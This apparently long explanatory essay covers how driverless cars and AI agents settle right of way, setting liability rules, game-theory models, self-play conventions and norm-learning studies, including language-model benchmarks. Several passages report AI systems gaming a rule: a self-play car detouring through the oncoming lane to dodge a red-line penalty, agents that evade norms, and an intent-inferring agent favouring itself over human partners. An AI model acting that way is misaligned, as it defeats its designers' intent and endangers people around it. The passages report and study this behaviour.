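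A stricter standard for driverless cars may thus make the cars safer and the people around them more careless. Di and colleagues used real crash data to calibrate how heavily drivers and the maker weigh crashes against the cost of care, but they simulated the drivers' growing carelessness and did not observe it. The model also doesn't cover collisions between two companies' cars, because it has only one maker, which bears the whole loss when two driverless cars collide. The researchers leave competing makers to future work.

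### Agents that count their own responsibility

Instead of waiting for a court to impose a cost, a designer can make an agent count responsibility as a cost when it plans. In Mu and Najib's version, agent $i$ tries to maximise

$$u_i = \text{expected reward}_i - \lambda \times \text{responsibility}_i$$

An agent's responsibility is its Shapley share of the risk, and $\lambda$ is the weight the agent gives it. Each agent chooses the best probabilities for its actions given what the others do. The aim is to find an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own probabilities.

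In their snowy junction example, if neither car brakes, the car that is better at stopping bears a responsibility of 0.64 and the other 0.24. Suppose we add to the example that braking delays each car by 3 units of time, and that each car's decision depends only on time and responsibility.

| Weight on responsibility ($\lambda$) | What the cars do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither brakes | 100% |
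| 10 | Only the better stopper brakes | 20% |
| 50 | Both brake | 12% |

With a weight of 10, the car with better brakes saves 6.4 units of responsibility by braking, more than the 3 it loses in time. Once it is braking, the car with worse brakes would save only 0.8 by braking too, so it keeps going. The difference in their brakes therefore determines which car yields, as a right-of-way rule would.

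Two identical cars with perfect brakes would have no such difference. Either could yield, so they would again face the game of going and waiting. Someone also has to choose $\lambda$, and a company that wants its cars to arrive sooner can set it low unless damages or a regulator make that expensive.

Damages are a weak deterrent if courts assign too little blame. As Triantafyllou and colleagues point out, bad evidence can't distort a method that never blames anyone, but such a method also deters nothing. In the game, if each agent paid only 5 of its 20 in losses after a crash and a public fund paid the rest, each would go a third of the time and crashes would rise to 11% of encounters.

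### Should foreseeing a mistake increase the blame?

Good driving software predicts what other road users will do, including their mistakes. If courts blame a company more because its car predicted another car's mistake but failed to avoid the collision, the company may prefer a car that doesn't predict mistakes. If courts ignore what the car predicted, a car with priority may proceed even when it predicts that the other car won't stop.

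Triantafyllou and colleagues found a version of the first problem in a simulation. One agent steered through a grid in which some squares carried heavy penalties. A second agent could override it for a small penalty, and decided when to do so based on its predictions of what the first would do. When blame was measured by how much the second agent could have improved the outcome by changing its own behaviour alone, it got the least blame when its predictions were accurate, as one would expect. This was not the case under the Shapley value.

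A court can partly avoid choosing between these two problems, because it can also judge a company by what its car *should* have foreseen. Suppose a clear rule gives car A priority, but a bug makes car B go anyway in one meeting out of ten. A's maker could install a perfect predictor, which would let A wait in those meetings at a loss of 1 each time. Without the predictor, the cars crash in those meetings and lose 40 between them.

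| Who pays for a crash | A's average cost per meeting without a predictor | With a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| B pays everything | 0 | 0 if A goes anyway, 0.1 if it waits |
| A pays 30% if it foresaw B's mistake | 0 | 0.1 |
| A pays 30% if a competent system would have foreseen it | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Only the third rule gives A's maker a reason to install the predictor. Courts already take this approach with people. In the Ever Smart case, the judge considered what a proper lookout would have told the ship's master, so the master gained nothing by failing to keep one.

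The rule should also require a car that foresees more than a competent system would to act on what it foresees. Otherwise, its maker could use an unusually good predictor to decide when to push ahead. The standard will be hard to set at first, because if no company's cars can predict a certain mistake, an injured passenger will struggle to show that a competent system would have predicted it.

An unclear norm makes this harder because the other car may be following a defensible reading of the norm rather than making a mistake. Both cars then have equal reason to predict and avoid each other. If both predict a conflict and wait, they avoid a crash but neither can proceed.

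### The last clear chance

Courts faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century. The doctrine of last clear chance let a careless victim recover damages despite the old all-or-nothing rule if the other party carelessly missed the last chance to avoid the accident. The doctrine is usually traced to the English case *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which a wagon ran over a donkey whose owner had left it on a public road with its front feet tied together. The owner could recover even if he had been careless, because the driver could have avoided the animal.

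American courts had to decide whether the last clear chance doctrine applied only if the party who could still have prevented the accident knew about the danger. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, if the injured person was helpless, the other party is liable for a danger it should have noticed. If the injured person could have escaped but was not paying attention, the other party is liable only if it actually knew of the danger. In the second situation, a driver who never looked is better off than one who looked and reacted badly. The same rule would give a driverless-car company a reason to avoid predicting other drivers' inattention.

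In *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916), however, the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, ruled against a railway company even though its driver could not have stopped in time. Two men had driven a cart onto a level crossing without looking. The driver of an electric railway car saw them and braked, but the brakes were defective and the car killed one of the men. With good brakes it would have stopped in time. The company argued in effect that it had had no last chance to avoid the collision, but it lost because its own earlier carelessness had taken that chance away. By the same reasoning, a company that left out an ordinary predictor could not defend itself by saying that its car had foreseen nothing.

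Taken literally, the last clear chance doctrine would be a poor way to divide a loss between two machines. Suppose two cars approach the same point at 10 m/s. One brakes at up to 5 m/s² and needs 10 m to stop, while the other brakes at up to 8 m/s² and needs 6.25 m. The second car can still avoid the crash for almost 0.4 seconds after the first no longer can, so it would bear the whole loss because it has better brakes.

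Comparative fault avoids this because a judge can treat a late chance to brake as one reason among several for assigning a larger share of the blame. The Supreme Court of California abandoned last clear chance for that reason when it adopted comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab*. But the share still has to be large enough to influence carmakers. If the car with priority bears no liability whenever the other car was clearly in the wrong, its maker has little reason to improve its braking.

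### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

A duty to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes can let other drivers exploit the car that follows it. If car A always gives way once another car moves, the other driver can go first every time, whoever has priority. Liability law never applies because there is no crash. A loses 1 at every meeting, while the pushy driver loses nothing.

A could stop this by occasionally refusing to give way. If the other driver would bear the full crash loss of 40, A would only have to hold its course slightly more than one time in 40 to make waiting the better choice for that driver. But no company could defend a car that deliberately crashed in 2.5% of such encounters, and a court would be right to hold that against the company.

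It is uncertain how often people exploit driverless cars in practice. Di and colleagues cite research by Adam Millard-Ball suggesting that pedestrians may step out in front of a driverless car that has the right of way, because they trust it to stop. They also cite work by Chatterjee and Davis in which human drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as driverless cars become common. Both results come from game-theory models of what self-interested people would do, not from observations of actual behavior.

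In 2016, Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars in London unmarked so that other drivers would not bully them. In 2009, a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop because its caution kept it from taking its turn. This is weak evidence that people exploit self-driving cars, since the human drivers there may have treated everyone that way. The many rear-end crashes into Waymos are also weak evidence, because a driver who hits a stopped car was more likely inattentive than trying to take advantage of it.

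Google and later Waymo responded by making their cars more assertive. That is sensible for one company, but it could cause problems if every company does the same, because two assertive cars are more likely to meet. Fines for taking another car's turn would deter pushing ahead without requiring anyone to risk a crash. In the game, a fine just over 1 would be enough if the authorities caught every offender, and a fine just over 10 if they caught one in ten. Driverless cars record nearly everything around them, so evidence would be easier to get than it is now, if the public accepted being reported by these cars.

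## Can agents be trained to anticipate how others will read a rule?

Fines and damages come after two agents have disagreed about whose turn it was. An agent that knew beforehand how the other would read the rule could often avoid the dispute. At a four-way stop, a car needs three abilities to do this, and it may have one without the others. It must learn the local norm, such as going in order of arrival. It must predict the other car's reading, which may differ if that car's maker coded the statute instead of the handbook. If the two readings conflict, it must also get through the junction without a crash or a standoff.

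Agents can already learn a norm from surprisingly little evidence when everyone around them follows the same one. Much less is known about the other two abilities, because most experiments contain only one correct norm for the agent to find.

### Two conventions at one junction

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises in simulation against copies of itself and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. The copies improve together, so they usually coordinate well, but they have only learned to coordinate with each other.

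Suppose two companies use self-play to train delivery robots for corridor junctions, where no law applies. Company A's robots learn to yield to a robot on their right, and company B's learn to yield to one on their left. Each convention works perfectly within its own fleet, and neither earns more reward than the other, so which one a fleet learns is a matter of chance. This is what happens when the fleets meet:

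| Position of B's robot | A's robot | B's robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the right of A's robot | Waits | Waits | Standoff |
| On the left of A's robot | Goes | Goes | Crash |

Every mixed meeting fails, and neither company's own tests would have revealed the problem. With the losses from the go-or-wait game, the average combined loss per meeting would rise from 1 to 22.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, produced a clash between driving conventions in a simple traffic simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent scored well with the group it had trained with but worse among nine agents that had learned the opposite convention.

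The mismatch can be severe in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited supply of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues found that one kind of self-play agent averaged 24 points out of 25 with its training partner, but only 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same method. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". The same problem appeared with a tiny version of the game in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), where 30 training runs split between two conventions and agents with different conventions miscoordinated.

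A strange convention can also go unnoticed because it is safe among copies of the same agent. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to drive in reality. They set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road yielded, and hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one meeting. The copies were using something other than the marked priority to settle who went first.

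When the same program drove among cars controlled by other software in a standard simulator, two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the program relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They had not rewarded it for yielding, and they say they have not yet found a general algorithm for determining whether a car has yielded. This kind of gap makes it hard to train a program on any right-of-way norm, because developers need a way to detect compliance before they can reward it.

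An agent can also learn to get around a test that is too narrow. The Tartu program lost points for crossing a red-light line, so it sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a related behaviour, norm avoidance, in which an agent games a norm that its designer meant it to follow.

### Learning the local convention from a few examples

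The most direct remedy is to show the agent how its future partners behave. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept self-play but added a small set $\mathcal{D}$ of situations $s$ and the actions $a$ that members of the existing group had taken in them. Training then pushes the agent's policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\text{expected reward}+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The second term is higher when the agent would probably have done what the group did, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

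In the traffic simulation, self-play with 20 observations was enough to get the agent onto the correct side of the road, but an agent that only imitated the observations drove badly. The method needs so few observations because self-play teaches the agent to drive, and the observations only have to move it towards one of two conventions. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as enlarging the set of starting points from which self-play arrives at the existing convention.

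Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. They trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a penalty for straying from what the imitator would do. They tested the second network in recorded traffic in which every other road user repeated its original movements.

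| Training method | Human driving data | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Imitation, with some fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

The anchored cars also kept longer following distances and yielded at junctions more often. Increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours made no clear difference to at-fault collisions.

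These results have a weakness that matters for right of way. A replayed driver never reacts, so the car cannot negotiate with it, and some collisions are unavoidable because the replayed driver hits the car. The researchers therefore count only collisions that the car caused according to a standard benchmark, so they had to adopt a rule for assigning fault before they could measure the collision rate. On the 200 hardest interactions, the rate of these collisions was between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how to test collision avoidance fairly.

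Other developers encode human habits differently. Gigaflow, a 2025 system that used no human driving data, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, but its developers had to tune nine rewards by hand. *SPACeR* (2025) replaces most of that tuning with a large model of human driving, which rewards the agent for behaving like a person during self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such a model is an extra system to maintain, and that tying self-play to recorded driving keeps the agent from discovering better ways to drive. For a custom about who goes first, however, the aim is to match what local people do.

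Agents cannot learn the local custom at four-way stops from a map alone. The Tartu map covers 436 km of lanes, but it did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs or show how drivers treat them. Half an hour of recorded driving from each new city would be easy to add, and Sisask and colleagues suggest combining self-play with human data. It is unknown whether such a short recording would include enough cases of cars arriving at almost the same time for agents to learn the custom.

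These methods test only the first ability, learning a norm. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group already has one stable convention. If half the drivers in a town wait for a full stop and the rest inch forward, the recordings will contain both habits, and an agent trained to imitate the average may do something that neither set of drivers expects.

### Avoiding conventions that nobody has agreed on

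When there is no existing group to copy, an agent can avoid depending on an arbitrary convention. Hu and colleagues developed a method for this called other-play. They illustrate it with two strangers who must each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the levers that pay 1. A separately trained partner will probably have settled on a different one, so they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The lever paying 0.9 is the only one that both can identify without prior agreement. Choosing it yields 0.1 points less than matching on a lever that pays 1, but it lets an agent coordinate with a partner it has never trained with.

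In general, other-play looks for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where

- $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two agents' parts of the policy
- $J$ is the total reward they earn together
- $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the nine equal levers
- $\phi$ is one of these relabellings, picked at random for the partner.

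For the delivery robots, a developer could randomly give one robot a mirror-image view of the junction during training. A partner that yields to the right in its mirrored view yields to the left in reality, so each robot would keep meeting partners with the opposite convention, and neither yielding to the right nor yielding to the left would earn much reward. A rule such as "the robot nearer the junction goes first" would still earn reward because mirroring doesn't change it. That rule would fail when both robots are equally near, and they would need some other difference to decide which goes first.

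In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3. When the agents had an additional training task designed for the game, other-play raised the score from 17.7 to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This suggests that avoiding private codes also helps when the partner is a person, though the sample was small.

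The algorithm must be given the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these automatically is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one at the level below, and report competitive results without supplying any symmetries. Hu and colleagues had tried this approach and failed, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the levels at the same time.

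Other-play comes closest of these methods to the third ability, because it prepares an agent for a partner whose convention is unknown. However, it assumes that the partner's designer is also trying to coordinate with strangers. Applying it to the wrong features could also be harmful. Driving on the right is as arbitrary as choosing one of nine equal levers, but a car that did not rely on it would be useless. Developers would therefore need to copy existing conventions and use other-play only for situations that no convention covers.

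### Working out the rule itself

Imitation gives an agent habits but no explicit rule, so it is hard to tell what the agent expects others to do. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, have agents infer the rules directly. An agent starts with a list of possible norms and updates its belief in each one after every action it observes:

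$$P(\text{norm}\mid\text{action})\propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{norm})\,P(\text{norm})$$

It calculates the first term on the right by planning what someone would do if that norm were in force.

Suppose an autonomous car assigns equal probability to two local rules, yielding to the right and going in order of arrival. It then detects a driver who arrived first waiting for a later car on the right. If 90% of drivers would wait under the yield-to-the-right rule and 10% would wait under the order-of-arrival rule, the probability it assigns to yield-to-the-right rises from 50% to 90%. A second such observation raises it to nearly 99%.

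Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated village where agents picked apples and cleaned a river. A newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five of 68 possible norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods based on trial and error can take millions. One exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer often had to chase the cleaner to pay, and the newcomer took the delays as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

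The newcomer also became confident of many norms that nobody was deliberately following. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. Others came from coincidences, such as a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, which the villagers never broke because the river never got that dirty. A driverless car could likewise infer that a lane is forbidden when it just happens to be empty.

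For ambiguous norms, the more serious problem is the assumption that all the others know and follow the same rules. Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers yield to the right and 40 go in order of arrival. Under the assumptions in the junction example, the car would become practically certain that everyone yields to the right, because that rule fits 20 more observations than order of arrival does. It would then be wrong about two drivers in five.

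A better method would estimate what share of drivers follows each rule, and so put the chance of a conflict at 40%. That would be the second ability, predicting another agent's reading of the rule. Driverless cars may be easier to predict than people, because a company's cars usually look alike and probably run much the same software. After observing ten of them at four-way stops, a rival's car might be able to predict what the eleventh will do. But a software update could make that prediction wrong overnight. It is also unclear whether a car's ability to predict well should increase its maker's blame.

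### Learning hidden norms from sanctions

Language-model agents might do well here, since they have read about many human customs. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can also learn norms they could not have read about. Each agent joined a simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop, that had one of 50 arbitrary hidden norms. Sixteen norms concerned queueing, such as a requirement that the line bend in an odd way. Eleven governed allocation, such as the order in which people could claim seats. The rest restricted where agents could go or how they moved.

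The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own goals. Whenever an agent broke the norm, a red cross appeared on it for everyone to see. The newcomer then applied its final belief about the norm in new situations, and succeeded only if it completed its task without a violation.

| | Queueing norms | Allocation norms | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
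| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% |

The difficulty was in discovering the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol followed it about twice as often when the researchers stated it. The human figure is somewhat inflated because it covers only 25 of the norms and counts the best performance on each. The researchers measured it this way mainly to show that the tasks were solvable.

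The models learned most from their own sanctions, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It observed other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but revised that assumption only when it was sanctioned itself. People reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own sanctions.

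This would be a dangerous way to learn right of way, because a car that learns only from its own mistakes has to make them, and the sanction may be a collision. A company can reduce the danger by sharing one car's experience with its whole fleet. Sanctions on the road are also much less clear than a red cross, since a horn could mean that the car went too soon, waited too long or did nothing wrong.

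Training did not help much. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It did best when trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether another agent's action would break the norm. This raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but it still rarely revised its beliefs after observing other agents. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

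NormGym tests the first ability under fairly easy conditions. Some agents break the norm, but a single norm applies to everyone, so no agent is ever sanctioned for following a different reading. Giving two groups in the same café different queueing rules would test the other two abilities.

### A crossing game with no rule

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Tsinghua University studied what people do when no rule determines who goes first. The 96 participants played a game in pairs, with one controlling a pedestrian and the other a car on crossing paths. They could change only their speed. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by speeding up or slowing down, and whoever passed first gained 50. A collision left the car's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

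The researchers sorted the 3,456 interactions between people by the two players' combined score and identified three principles that distinguished the high-scoring ones.

**Outcome predictability** means that it becomes clear early on who will go first. A neural network trained on the games estimates the probabilities that the pedestrian will pass first, that the car will pass first and that they will collide. The uncertainty at any moment is the entropy of these three probabilities:

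$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy $h$ is about 1.58 if all three outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.57 if one has a 90% probability and the others 5% each. In the best games it fell quickly, because one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In collisions it stayed high until late.

**Value alignment** means that one player pushes ahead while the other gives way. The researchers measure it with social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how much weight someone gives to another person's gains compared with their own. They express it as an angle:

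$$\theta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{self}}}\right)$$

The two rewards $r$ are estimates based on how fast each player has been moving. An angle of 0° is purely selfish and 90° is purely generous. In good games, the players' angles soon added up to about 90°, for example 20° for the one who went first and 70° for the one who yielded. A lower sum meant that both were racing, and a higher sum meant that both were holding back.

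A driverless car could use the angle to estimate whether another driver is about to yield, which would help with the second ability. But the angle describes movement and only suggests a motive, so a driver whose car slows down because of a malfunction would look generous.

**Advantage awareness** means recognising which agent is better placed to go first. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds and measured how often the car passed first. Based on the results, they instructed the closer or faster agent to accelerate and the other to hold its speed. Cars should also be slightly bolder than pedestrians, because cars lose fewer points in a collision.

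That last instruction shows the danger of learning norms from behaviour alone. It may accurately describe what the players did, but on a real road it would give priority to whoever is less likely to get hurt. A court would probably expect more care from the driver because the driver is less likely to get hurt.

### Inferring intent was not enough

Yang and colleagues then tested five lightweight language models from different developers, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. Each model replaced a human player for two seconds at each of 6,924 moments in the recorded games, while the opponent repeated its original movements. When given only a description of the game, four models had a higher estimated collision risk than people did. GPT-5.4-Mini had a lower risk, but it passed first less often.

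Telling a model to infer the other player's intent before acting did not significantly reduce the risk of collision. Telling the models to put safety first did reduce it, but made them too timid. Including the three principles in the prompt worked best. For three of the models, it brought the risk below the human level without making them pass first less often.

Language models are too slow to play the game live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. These networks then played with 24 new participants. When the prompt included the three principles, the combined score of the network and its human partner was nearly four times the baseline and 43% higher than the average for two people.

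Intent inference did better in the live tests than in the replays. The network that followed the principles had a combined score 51% higher than the one that inferred intent, which implies that the latter still scored roughly two and a half times the baseline. The network that inferred intent earned almost as many points for itself as the one that followed the principles, but the figures imply that its human partners scored at least a third less than the other network's partners. Inferring what another agent will do is evidently useful, but an agent can use that knowledge to get its own way.

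When each network in the study played a copy of itself, the versions without advantage awareness did consistently worse. This is a warning for two driverless cars, because identical agents, even if they are predictable and cooperative, still need some difference between them to decide which should go. Imitating people did not solve this, as none of the networks trained directly on the human games matched the one that followed the principles. The network trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poor ones, probably because it never learned to recover from a bad start.

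The prompt about intent tests the second ability, and the live games test part of the third, since the players had to work out who would go first without a shared rule. But neither player could claim priority under a law or custom. Two cars that each believe they have legal priority may be harder to coordinate than two players who know that neither has it.

### Signalling intent instead of predicting it

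An agent doesn't have to predict what another will do if the other can signal its next move, and the simplest signal is movement. In the best games at Tsinghua, one player's early acceleration made the order obvious. A car at a four-way stop could creep forward at 1 m/s to find out whether the other car will wait. If the creeping car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it can still stop within about 63 cm.

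Movement is easy to misread, though, as with the delivery robot's pause in Los Angeles. The Waymo that kept inching forward in Austin may have been signaling that it would go first, or only checking for space.

Lights and messages can be more specific, but their meanings are conventions too. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained pairs in which a speaker had to direct a listener to one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols. There are at least 6,840 incompatible codes for this. Speakers did poorly with listeners from other pairs because each pair had invented its own code. Two robotaxi fleets that each learned light signals through self-play would have the same problem.

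Engineers would therefore have to agree in advance on what the cars' signals mean. Before entering a junction, each car could broadcast whether it intends to go or wait, together with a random number. If both intend to go, the car with the higher number goes. If a car receives no reply from another equipped car, it waits. The random number breaks ties between identical cars, and the companies would not need to agree on what the traffic code means. As with the aircraft systems over Überlingen, this would work only if everyone obeyed the result.

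Such a system would also make fault easier to assign. If a car signals that it will wait and then goes, both cars' records will show the mismatch, and it will matter much less which of them stopped first. A company might program its cars to always signal that they will go, but against another car doing the same, its car would go first only half the time.

Messages cannot replace prediction while most drivers are human and have no way to send or receive them. People and programs can also misinterpret messages, as the tanker's master did at Jebel Ali. A car would still need to monitor the other car and brake if that car's movements don't match its message.
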